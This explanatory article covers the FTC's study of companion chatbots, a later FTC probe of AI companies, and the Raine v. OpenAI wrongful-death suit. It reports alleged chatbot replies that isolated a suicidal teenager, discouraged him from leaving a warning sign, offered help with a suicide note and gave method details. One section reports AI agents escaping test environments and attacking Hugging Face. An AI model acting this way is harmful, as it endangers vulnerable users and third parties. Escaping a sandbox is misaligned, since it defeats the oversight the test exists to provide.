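# The FTC inquiry and the wrongful-death lawsuits that preceded ChatGPT's age prediction

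## The January 2026 rollout and the two kinds of pressure reported with it

On 20 January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, are under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the rollout for consumer plans worldwide, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. Age prediction uses account data and behaviour, and does not require proof of age. Accounts it classifies as under 18 get a restricted version of ChatGPT called the teen experience. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can regain full access by verifying their age with a selfie sent to Persona, an outside identity-checking company.

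OpenAI justified the rollout by saying that young people deserve technology that protects their well-being, and that knowing who is young lets it "treat adults like adults". It mentioned no lawsuits or regulators. CNBC reported that OpenAI had introduced several safety features in recent months while facing "mounting scrutiny". As examples, it cited wrongful-death lawsuits, including one over a teenage boy's suicide, and a probe into chatbots' effects on children and teenagers by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition. CNBC did not claim that this scrutiny caused the rollout, and reporting the two together does not show that it did. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026), a short Bloomberg item, noted seven lawsuits from 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) mentions neither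 the FTC nor the lawsuits, and connects the rollout with OpenAI's plan to allow adult content on ChatGPT.

ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 800 million weekly users in January 2026, according to Reuters. Its replies come from a model, which OpenAI periodically replaces with a newer one. The first group of suits concerns GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. In Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, lawyers for some of the plaintiffs describe the litigation as arising from that model. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In December 2025, a month before the rollout, the company added principles for responding to users under 18, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for teens* (2026).

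| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI in San Francisco |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies, OpenAI among them, to answer questions about companion chatbots |
| 6 November 2025 | Plaintiffs file seven further suits against OpenAI in California |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI starts to roll out age prediction |
| 3 February 2026 | A San Francisco judge grants a petition to coordinate the California suits |
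| 15 October 2026 | Axios reports that the FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and another AI company, Anthropic |

### A study, an enforcement case and a private lawsuit

The FTC inquiry under way in January 2026 is a study of companion chatbots, so "probe" describes it only loosely. The commissioners voted 3–0 to send the seven companies orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which the FTC (2025) said allows it to conduct studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose". The agency chooses the subject and the recipients, and it can send the orders without suspecting any recipient of breaking the law or receiving a complaint from the public.

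The recipients still have to answer. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) explains that a 6(b) order can require written reports, or written answers to specific questions, about a company's business, conduct and management. A company that objects can petition the commission to narrow or cancel the order. If a company does not respond, the FTC can send a notice of default and go to federal court. After a thirty-day grace period, the company owes a penalty for each further day it fails to answer. The FTC cannot use the study itself to punish the conduct it examines, make a company change its product or compensate a family. The study usually produces information, parts of which the FTC can publish, and the FTC can also recommend legislation to Congress.

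In an enforcement investigation, by contrast, the FTC tries to determine whether a particular company has broken a particular law. The main consumer-protection law is the FTC Act's ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to them or to competition. The FTC investigates using civil investigative demands, which can require documents, physical objects, written answers and oral testimony. Reporters tend to call these demands subpoenas, but the FTC's consumer-protection bureau may use only the demands, not subpoenas, in such investigations.

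The FTC generally keeps its investigations secret until it brings a case, but one involving OpenAI became public in October 2026. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the agency had sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The agency asked for information about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to that summer. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, quoted OpenAI as saying it would "engage constructively with the FTC". The investigation cannot have been among the pressures behind the rollout, because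 it began months later.

The FTC can demand documents from a company without accusing it of anything. If the commissioners later have "reason to believe" that the company is breaking the law or has broken it, they can issue a complaint, which an administrative law judge hears inside the agency, or ask a federal court for an injunction. The company may settle by agreeing to an order without admitting liability. The FTC then takes public comments on the settlement, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make it final. If the company fights the complaint, it can appeal the administrative judge's decision to the full commission and then to a federal court of appeals. A company that loses is usually ordered to stop, and faces civil penalties for each later violation of the order. To get money for consumers by this route, the FTC has to sue again and show that a reasonable person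 would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

The families who sued OpenAI did not need an agency's approval, and they chose their own defendants and claims. They rely mostly on state law about dangerous products and negligence, whereas the FTC would rely on its own statute. Like the FTC, they can demand documents and testimony, but only after filing suit and only if the material is relevant to their case, and a judge settles any disputes. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public website, says a plaintiff can win compensatory damages for the loss, in some cases punitive damages meant to deter others, and an injunction ordering the defendant to do something or stop doing it. Damages go only to the people who sued, but an injunction won by a single family could in principle change ChatGPT for everyone.

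### The stages of a civil suit

The suits in the table are in California's state courts, where procedure is similar to that in federal court, though some names differ. A case opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened, the resulting legal claims and what the court should do. The plaintiff must then have someone else deliver the papers to the defendant. The defendant usually has 30 days to respond, according to CEB, which publishes guidance for California lawyers; in federal court, the limit is generally 21 days. Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Steps in a Lawsuit* warns that a defendant that ignores the papers risks losing by default, without a trial.

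Most defendants with lawyers file an answer, which admits or denies the allegations and raises defences. Before or alongside the answer, they can argue that even if every fact in the complaint were true, the law would give the plaintiff nothing. This challenge is called a demurrer in California and a motion to dismiss for failure to state a claim in federal court. A judge ruling on it assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only the legal question. When a newspaper reports that a judge has let a lawsuit "go forward", it often means the judge rejected such a challenge, and nobody has yet tested whether the events happened as the plaintiff says.

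The next step is discovery, in which each side hands over documents and questions the other's witnesses under oath. For a family suing a software company, this is the first chance to see internal records, such as the results of safety tests. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect terabytes of electronic data and testimony from company staff and outside experts. Much of this may never become public because, as U.S. Courts explains to journalists, evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record and reporters have no right to attend the questioning.

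Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial, by arguing that no factual dispute requires one. If the judge refuses and the parties do not settle, the case goes to trial. The plaintiff must prove the claims by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning they are more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal cases. According to U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement. The Sacramento library warns that reaching trial in California usually takes a year or more. Settlements often keep both the evidence and the sum confidential, and a family can receive a large payment without anyone deciding whether its account was right.

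California courts can also group similar cases into a coordinated proceeding, which a single judge manages. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy approved this for twelve suits, now the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. He also halted discovery motions and further challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge could take over, so the litigation was still at an early stage two weeks after the rollout. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. By then the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

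### Why a complaint proves nothing by itself

A court does not check the allegations in a complaint before accepting it. The New York State Courts tell people without lawyers that the opening pleading gives "one side of the story" and the defendant's answer gives the other. The same is true in California.

Complaints about chatbots can look stronger than they are because they often quote conversations at length. The quotations may well be accurate, but lawyers choose them from what may be months of messages, before the defendant has produced any documents. Even a genuine transcript leaves the hardest questions open, such as what the company knew about the risk and whether the chatbot's replies caused the death. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a law professor's post on The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the plaintiffs' petition "a partisan presentation" that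 is still potentially helpful. OpenAI has denied the allegations in the first of the suits, but neither its denial nor the complaint is a finding.

### Wrongful-death claims and survival actions

A death can give rise to two separate claims, and the families' suits often combine them. In a wrongful-death claim, relatives sue for their own loss, such as the loss of the dead person's company or financial support, and have to show that the defendant caused the death. In a survival action, the estate, or whoever the law recognises as the successor, brings claims that the dead person could have brought if still alive.

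The distinction explains the wording of the court papers, in which Cedric Lacey, one of the plaintiffs, sues "individually and as successor-in-interest to Decedent Amaurie Lacey". He sues individually for his own loss, and as successor-in-interest to pursue the claims that belonged to Amaurie. A jury might doubt that ChatGPT caused a death but still find that it harmed the person beforehand. The wrongful-death claim would then fail, but part of the survival action would remain.

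The plaintiffs' petition covered eight cases, the Raine suit and the seven from November 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's summary of the petition counts five with wrongful-death claims, and the other three involve no death. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The two youngest were the only minors in the eight cases, so even a perfect age prediction system would have moved only two of the eight users into the teen experience.

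## How the FTC's study of companion chatbots works and what it can lead to

Under section 6(b), the FTC can order reports from any company whose business affects commerce, including AI companies. The text on GovInfo, the federal government's site for official documents, exempts only banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and certain common carriers, such as railways.

### From the vote to the staff report

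The FTC's commissioners start a study by voting for it. On 10 September 2025 they issued the *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, which gives their reasons for studying companion chatbots. Media reports suggested that some companies had released these products without adequately checking for harm to children's safety and privacy. The commissioners also worried that children would tell sensitive things to a chatbot designed to communicate like a friend, and that companies might sell or exploit that information.

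The resolution lets staff use "any and all compulsory process" available to the agency. One of its legal bases is section 20 of the FTC Act, which governs civil investigative demands, so staff could issue those demands if they needed more than written answers.

Each company then received an order. The FTC's published sample, *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), gives the company 45 days from delivery to answer. A company that received its order on 11 September would have had until 26 October, unless staff agreed to more time. Within the first 14 days, the company must tell staff which questions it cannot fully answer from its own records and who has the missing information. The commission's secretary, Tabor (2025), sent the orders with a letter asking for a phone call by 25 September to discuss the timing and format of the answers. The order also encourages companies to propose narrower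 searches that would still give the FTC what it needs.

An official who prepared or supervised the answers must swear to them. If the company can answer only part of a question, it must supply what it has and explain the gap. It may withhold legally privileged material but must list it in enough detail for FTC staff to assess each claim of privilege. Federal law penalises false reports and failure to answer.

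The public may never see the companies' answers. The FTC has committed to publishing confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. With some statutory exceptions, it must also give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything the company has marked confidential. The families suing OpenAI therefore cannot count on the study for internal safety records and still need discovery in their own cases.

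DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the usual course of such a study. The agency picks a small group of companies, often five to ten. Staff read the companies' answers and write a report, often with recommendations to lawmakers and companies, which they need the commission's approval to publish. The process often takes years. The FTC sent orders for its study of data practices at large social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published the staff report in September 2024, three years and nine months later. At the same pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in June 2029, when the models the companies described in their answers will be long out of date. A study of partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers also ended in a staff report, which the FTC (2025) published on 17 January 2025.

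A study can affect companies well before the FTC issues any report. DLA Piper suggested that chatbot companies review their product features, advertising, methods of increasing engagement and internal governance because of the inquiry. Having to explain under oath why it rejected a safeguard also gives a company some reason to adopt one, although that incentive alone does not show why OpenAI acted when it did.

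The firm says that the FTC does not use the answers to a 6(b) study for law enforcement, but that a study can influence which cases the agency pursues later. Staff who learned of a possible violation would probably open a separate investigation and demand the evidence through it.

### The orders of September 2025

The FTC announced the orders on 11 September. The seven recipients were:

- Alphabet, the parent company of Google
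- Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters
- Instagram
- Meta Platforms, which owns Instagram
- OpenAI
- Snap, the company behind Snapchat
- X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok

Some of the companies in the inquiry could already cite protections. Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) quoted a Character.AI spokesperson saying the company had put "a tremendous amount of resources" into safety, including a separate version for users under 18.

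The vote was unanimous, but the commission has five seats and only three commissioners were serving: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman, Melissa Holyoak and Mark Meador. In its announcement, the FTC listed eight things it wanted to know about the companies:

- how they make money from users' engagement
- how they process what users write and generate replies
- how they develop and approve characters, the personas a chatbot can take on
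- how they measure, test and monitor for harm before and after release
- how they reduce harm, particularly to children
- what they tell users and parents about features, risks, the intended audience and data collection
- how they enforce their own rules, such as age restrictions
- how they use or share personal information from conversations

Ferguson described the study as a way to protect children while keeping the United States a leader in AI. The two other commissioners published their own statements.

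In *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak Regarding Issuance of Section 6(b) Orders*, Holyoak (2025) wrote that she had encouraged the commission to do such a study, citing her speeches from April and June 2025. The Raine family sued in late August, so their lawsuit cannot have been the origin of the idea. Her reasons were reports of "alarming interactions" between chatbots and young users, and reports that employees might have warned their companies that they were doing too little to protect these users. She expected the companies' answers to show which age groups use companion chatbots, for how long, and whether the companies offer parental controls.

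The lawsuit is much more prominent in the other statement. Meador (2025) began *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* with the death of Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI sixteen days earlier. He cited their complaint's claims about ChatGPT's replies as allegations. He then called the case "not an outlier", citing press reports about other chatbots, and said it was still far from clear whether and why advanced models behave in the ways alleged.

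Meador also wrote that chatbots are "products like any other" and that their makers must comply with consumer-protection law. He said the commission "should not hesitate to act" if later, targeted investigations showed violations. His statement showed the seven companies that at least one of the three commissioners voting on the study was already thinking about enforcement, though it does not bind the agency or a court hearing the families' claims.

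### Questions about age and testing

The sample order defines "AI companion" broadly enough to include ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that many people would not call a companion. The definition covers any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational or professional advice, or entertainment. A chatbot that helps with homework could qualify even if nobody treats it as a friend.

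The order groups users as children under 13, teens aged 13 to 17, all minors, young adults aged 18 to 24, and people 25 or older. Companies must also use any other age ranges under 25 that they track in their ordinary business. For each product, they must report monthly figures by age group, including active users, subscribers and revenue. They must also give the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile for daily chat sessions and minutes spent. The 95th percentile matters because an average could hide a small group of teenagers who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

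A company can break down its figures by age only as accurately as it knows its users' ages. If it relies on the birth date people enter when they sign up, a 12-year-old who claims to be 20 will appear in the report as a young adult.

The FTC's questions on testing begin with the period before release. A company must describe how it trained, tested and audited each product, and whether it did so differently for different age groups. This includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The company must also list the protective measures it considered before release, say which ones it adopted, and explain why it did not adopt the others. Finally, it must give the standards a version had to meet and the job title of whoever approved its release.

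The FTC asks how each company detects harmful replies after release, for example through automated classifiers, human reviewers or user complaints. For each reply the company itself has linked to harm, it must give the date, the affected user's age group if applicable, and what it did in response. The FTC's term for harm, "negative impact", covers any actual or potential adverse effect connected with a chatbot's replies, design or use, including excessive use. Companies must also produce documents about concerns their employees raised, which could show whether managers were warned before the public was.

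One question is about age checks. The company must describe every method it uses or has considered to "assess, verify, or estimate" a user's age, its research on each method, and its reasons for rejecting any of them. It must also explain what happens when a user writes something that suggests they are a minor, and provide any tests of these systems. Most of the order covers January 2022 onward, but this question has no starting date. If OpenAI had considered age prediction earlier and set it aside, it would have had to tell the FTC why.

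The FTC also asks how a company decides whether to allow sexually themed conversations, how common these are among minors, and how many people in each age group have turned on settings such as parental controls. Parental controls may protect very few teenagers if most families never turn them on.

### COPPA and what a company knows about age

The main federal law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, which Congress passed in 1998. The FTC enforces it through the COPPA Rule, first issued in 1999. A covered service must tell parents about its practices and get their verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. The agency revised the rule in 2013 and 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with the latest changes, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification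 Technologies Under COPPA* (2026).

A service's duties under COPPA depend on its audience. A service aimed primarily at children must treat all its users as children. A mixed-audience service, which is directed to children but not primarily, can separate children from older users and seek parental consent only for the children. ChatGPT is most naturally described as a general-audience service, which has COPPA duties only when it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child under 13.

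Under this test, a company can avoid legal duties by not learning a user's age. Suppose an 11-year-old opens an account on a general-audience service with a false birth date, and nothing else reveals the child's age. The company has no actual knowledge of the child's age, so COPPA does not require it to contact a parent. If the company then introduces an age check that identifies the user as 11, it does have actual knowledge. The FTC's *COPPA* policy statement of February 2026 gives this example. The company now has to get a parent's consent or stop collecting the child's information. A competitor that never checked would have no such duty towards the same child, unless it learned the child's age in some other way.

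Checking a user's age can also conflict with COPPA, which generally requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information from a child. A company may need a selfie, an identity document or data about behaviour to work out whether a user is a child. Read strictly, the law could require the company to get a parent's consent before it knows that the user is a child.

OpenAI's age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18, while COPPA covers only children under 13. An account classified as under 18 might belong to a 17-year-old or a 10-year-old, so the classification alone probably does not give OpenAI actual knowledge that a user is under 13. The case for actual knowledge would be stronger if the user had also mentioned being in fifth grade, since a company can gain such knowledge from sources other than an age check. The FTC's statement does not set a confidence level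 at which an estimate becomes knowledge.

### What the FTC has permitted since February 2026

The FTC has tried to remove the problem of needing parental consent to check a user's age. It held a workshop on age verification on 28 January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Signals Relaxed COPPA Enforcement for Age-Verification Technologies*, and issued a policy statement on 25 February. Under the statement, the FTC will not bring a COPPA case against a general-audience or mixed-audience service merely for collecting, using or disclosing personal information without parental consent in order to determine a user's age.

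The FTC uses "age verification" broadly here, to include checks that confirm a user's age, tools that estimate it, and tools that infer a likely age from various signals. Age prediction belongs to the last group. The term also covers the selfie that an adult sends to Persona to regain full access to ChatGPT.

To benefit, a company has to meet six conditions:

- It uses the information only to determine age.
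- It shares the information only with outside companies it has reasonable grounds to trust, and gets written assurances that they will protect it, use it for nothing else and delete it promptly.
- It deletes the information promptly once it has served that purpose.
- It explains the collection clearly to parents and children in its privacy policy.
- It keeps the information reasonably secure.
- It takes reasonable steps to determine that the method is likely to give reasonably accurate results.

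The company must also comply with the rest of the COPPA Rule. The FTC did not specify an acceptable error rate, so a company has to judge what "reasonably accurate" means.

These conditions fit a selfie check better than age prediction. A company can collect a selfie for one purpose and then delete it. Age prediction uses account data and behaviour, much of which OpenAI would have anyway because it runs the chatbot. The statement does not explain how the single-purpose and deletion conditions apply to information that a company also needs for something else. It may protect only the use of that information to estimate age, so the company could still be liable for the original collection if the user turns out to be under 13.

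The FTC's policy statement lets a company check users' ages without first getting parental consent, but once the company has actual knowledge that a user is a child, the ordinary COPPA duties still apply. In *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*, White quoted Laura Riposo VanDruff, a former FTC official now at a law firm, who said this "puts companies in a bind". Checking ages would follow the FTC's preferred policy, but it would also increase companies' legal risk if their systems for handling children's data were inadequate. Knowing that a user is a minor can also create duties under state law.

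Julie Dawson of Yoti, a company that sells age checks, was more optimistic and suggested that formal rules might begin to resolve the "actual knowledge" paradox in 2026. The FTC did announce plans to review the COPPA Rule with age checks in mind. Its February policy statement stays in effect until it publishes final amendments on age checks or withdraws the statement. The policy gives companies no enforceable rights, and the agency can still investigate individual cases.

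The commissioners approved the policy 2–0, and the FTC's website now lists Holyoak as a former commissioner. In the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, who heads its consumer-protection bureau, called age-verification technologies "some of the most child-protective technologies to emerge in decades". The policy encourages age checks but does not require them. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction five weeks before the policy came out, so it started without this assurance.

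### Teenagers aged 13 to 17

The two minors in the first eight lawsuits were 16 and 17, too old for COPPA, which does not require companies to ask a parent before collecting personal information from anyone 13 or older. In September 2025, Insurance Journal reported that members of Congress had tried for years without success to extend the protections to older teenagers. They were still debating a bill known as COPPA 2.0 in August 2026, according to Clym's *Children's online privacy looks different this school year, even without COPPA 2.0* (2026).

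To protect teenagers, the FTC has to rely mainly on its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which has no age limit. A deception case would focus on what the company told people. Suppose a company advertised that its age restrictions kept minors away from sexual conversations, while its own tests showed that the restrictions often failed. The FTC could argue that the claim was likely to mislead parents about something important to their decision to let their children use the product. It would not have to prove that the chatbot had injured a particular teenager.

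The FTC could win an unfairness case even if the company had made no false promise, but it would need evidence about the injury, whether users could reasonably have avoided it, and whether the product's benefits outweighed it. Each of these points could be disputed in a case about a chatbot used by teenagers.

The first dispute would be about injury. Serious physical harm would plainly be substantial, but the FTC would have to connect it to something the company did, such as releasing a model without adequate tests. The FTC could also argue that the practice was *likely* to cause harm, in which case internal test results and patterns of complaints might matter more than any one user's history.

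The company could argue that parental controls and warnings make the harm avoidable. The FTC might answer that parents cannot avoid a danger in private conversations they do not know about, and that a teenager in distress would have trouble recognising it. The number of families who use the controls would be useful evidence for either side.

The company would also stress the chatbot's benefits, such as help with schoolwork. But the FTC might object only to the absence of a particular safeguard, rather than to offering a chatbot at all. The relevant comparison would then be between the harm that safeguard could prevent and the benefits of leaving it out, including lower costs and fewer adults wrongly restricted. The company's reasons for rejecting the safeguard would be central. The FTC asks for those reasons in its 6(b) order, although it would ordinarily have to seek them again in an enforcement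 investigation.

The FTC can apply the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices to conduct that Congress never anticipated, and a settlement or court order could require a company to treat teenagers differently. But enforcement is slow because the agency has to prove its case against each company, and the ban does not explicitly require chatbot makers to check ages in advance. A first violation of the ban usually brings an order to stop, while the FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation of the COPPA Rule. A company may therefore face a more immediate financial risk for mishandling a 12-year-old's data than for harming a 16-year-old.

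### The separate investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* said the investigation concerned the risk their technology may pose to consumers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped testing environments and conducted cyberattacks.

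The best-known incident involved OpenAI models that broke out of a test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. She also reported that Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said AI companies were trying to frighten Americans into supporting regulation that would protect the leading firms from smaller competitors. So he was suspicious of the companies' calls for more safety rules even while the FTC was investigating their safety.

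Curi, who first reported the civil investigative demands of 14 October, also reported that the agency planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other organisations later. On 26 October, the FTC sent demands for testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) quoted no OpenAI executive as having received one. An FTC spokesperson said only that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

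| | Study of companion chatbots | Investigation of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 6(b), with no suspected violation needed | The ban on unfair or deceptive practices |
| Start | Orders announced on 11 September 2025 | Opened in summer 2026 and confirmed on 30 September |
| Main subject | Effects of chatbots on children and teenagers | Safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy |
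| Information sought | Sworn written answers and documents | Documents and executives' testimony |
| Possible penalties | Penalties for failing to answer or for false answers | If the FTC brings and wins a case, an order to change conduct, then civil penalties for breaking that order; money for consumers may require a further suit |

Both inquiries cover safeguards, privacy and what companies tell the public, and a misleading safety claim could concern teenagers as easily as cyberattacks. But neither Curi nor Walker linked the investigation to the chatbot study, and the incidents they described were security failures, a different kind of harm from the one the families allege.

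### Results by December 2026

By early December 2026, almost fifteen months after the orders, the FTC had published no report or findings from the study and had announced no case arising from it. Given how long the social media study took, the lack of a report is little evidence of what the companies' answers contained. The agency might also have opened an unannounced investigation because of those answers.

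When OpenAI began using age prediction in January 2026, the FTC's study was four months old. The FTC had sent the company detailed questions about its age checks and its treatment of minors, but the study had not led to any order requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

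## Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, then searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. On 26 August they filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, in San Francisco Superior Court. They amended their complaint on 22 October, and OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. Some reports give the wrong year for Adam's death; MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) has 2024.

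The parents sued three linked OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive. They also sued up to ten employees and ten investors whose names they do not yet know, alleging that these people helped rush GPT-4o to release or pressed the company to do so.

### From homework helper to confidant

According to *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025), Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemical symbols, the Hundred Years' War, Spanish verbs and universities. In October, he asked about California's driving rules. By November, he was using ChatGPT to explore his interests, including music, jiu-jitsu and Japanese fantasy comics.

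Late that autumn, Adam began to write about loneliness and anxiety, and said he had felt nothing after his dog and his grandmother died. According to his parents, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more, but did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. When he wrote that life seemed meaningless, it discussed nihilism and asked what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family and wanted to see them happy.

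Many of these replies would look harmless on their own. The parents object to the pattern, in which ChatGPT validated whatever Adam wrote, kept the conversation going and acted as a "confidant and therapist".

In December 2024, Adam told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know he could end his life. His parents argue that this message should have triggered all of OpenAI's safety measures. The reply they quote expressed sympathy and described the thought as common among anxious people. They allege that from January 2025, ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods in detail. In March and early April, he uploaded photographs of self-harm injuries. They allege that ChatGPT correctly identified the injuries but continued the conversation.

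The parents also accuse ChatGPT of drawing Adam away from people who might have helped him. After he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT suggested that his brother knew only part of him, and ended its reply with "Still your friend". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If the quotation is fair, it is among the most damaging in the complaint, because Adam was saying that he wanted to be stopped.

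Five days before he died, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. They allege that ChatGPT then offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that on his last night it gave him technical advice on his preparations and presented his wish to die as understandable. His mother found him a few hours later.

Even in the parents' excerpts, ChatGPT's last exchange with their son includes an invitation to talk before he did "anything final". The parents treat this as one more attempt to keep him engaged when he needed real help. It could also be read as an attempt to delay him, and the surrounding text would affect which reading is more convincing.

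### The complaint's figures

Raine and Raine, in *First Amended Complaint*, use these figures to argue that Adam's use of ChatGPT and his distress increased together:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chats per day | A few dozen in January 2025 | More than 300 by April |
| Time spent per day | Under one hour in December 2024 | An average of 3.7 hours by March |
| Messages flagged for self-harm per week | Two or three in December 2024 | More than 20 by April |

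Elsewhere the parents say the daily total eventually passed 650 messages. According to another passage, Adam himself sent over 300 in a single day, though it is unclear whether that was typical of his final weeks or a peak. The two figures may be compatible, since the higher one counts messages in both directions.

OpenAI has moderation software that scores text and images for the probability that they contain self-harm, violence or sexual content. According to the parents, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. When they present these figures, the parents do not explain how they obtained the scores. This matters because they say OpenAI tracked the crisis "in real-time". Scores recorded by OpenAI's systems while Adam was alive would be much stronger evidence of what the company knew than scores produced later by running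 the same messages through the software.

The parents also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. These totals do not separate encouragement from help, since a reply urging Adam to call a suicide hotline would presumably count as a mention too.

OpenAI's moderation software gave Adam's final photograph a self-harm score of zero, although his parents say the company advertises accuracy of up to 99.8 per cent for self-harm content. The score supports their claim that the safeguards failed, but it also makes it harder to argue that OpenAI's systems detected the danger that night, at least from the photograph alone. The parents say the company could have analysed whole conversations for signs such as growing isolation and talk of a date, and that this would have identified Adam as being at high risk.

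ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details from earlier chats, had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". If so, he had told ChatGPT his age, and OpenAI did not need age prediction to learn that he was a minor.

The parents argue that OpenAI could have used the technology that blocks copyrighted material to end conversations about suicide. They point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce the full text of a book still under copyright, and that it once refused to make Adam an image of a public figure. In both examples, ChatGPT turned down a single request, and after refusing the image it offered to help with something else. OpenAI could evidently block particular outputs, but neither example shows it ending a conversation.

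### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

The parents trace the alleged failures to the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. They allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, and that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Citing press reports, they say the company squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. Two leaders of its safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of the launch. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

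The parents base a more specific argument on OpenAI's own test results. In August 2025 the company published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for its newer model GPT-5, which included scores for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent in a category covering instructions for self-harm when testers asked one harmful question at a time, and 73.5 per cent in tests with several rounds of conversation. The parents infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before release, although people use ChatGPT in long exchanges. The scores come from different tests, so the gap may partly reflect harder questions, but a failure rate of about a quarter would still be serious for a product that teenagers use.

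On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post about users in distress. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quoted the company as saying its priority was making sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse". OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a chatbot that points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The parents call this an admission that the company knew about the flaw. But the post does not establish when OpenAI discovered it, and the parents need that date to prove that the company knew before Adam died.

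### The alleged changes to the rules on self-harm

The amended complaint mainly adds an account of OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. The parents allege that the company weakened its rules on self-harm twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users engaged. The passages they quote from the published rules support some parts of this account better than others.

The parents begin with guidelines that they say applied from July 2022. These listed self-harm among several kinds of inappropriate content and called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that". The parents say this required ChatGPT to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm". The quoted definition is narrower, covering content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". It would probably cover a request for instructions, but it might not cover a message from a teenager who wrote only that he felt hopeless.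 The passage does not say how ChatGPT should answer such a message.

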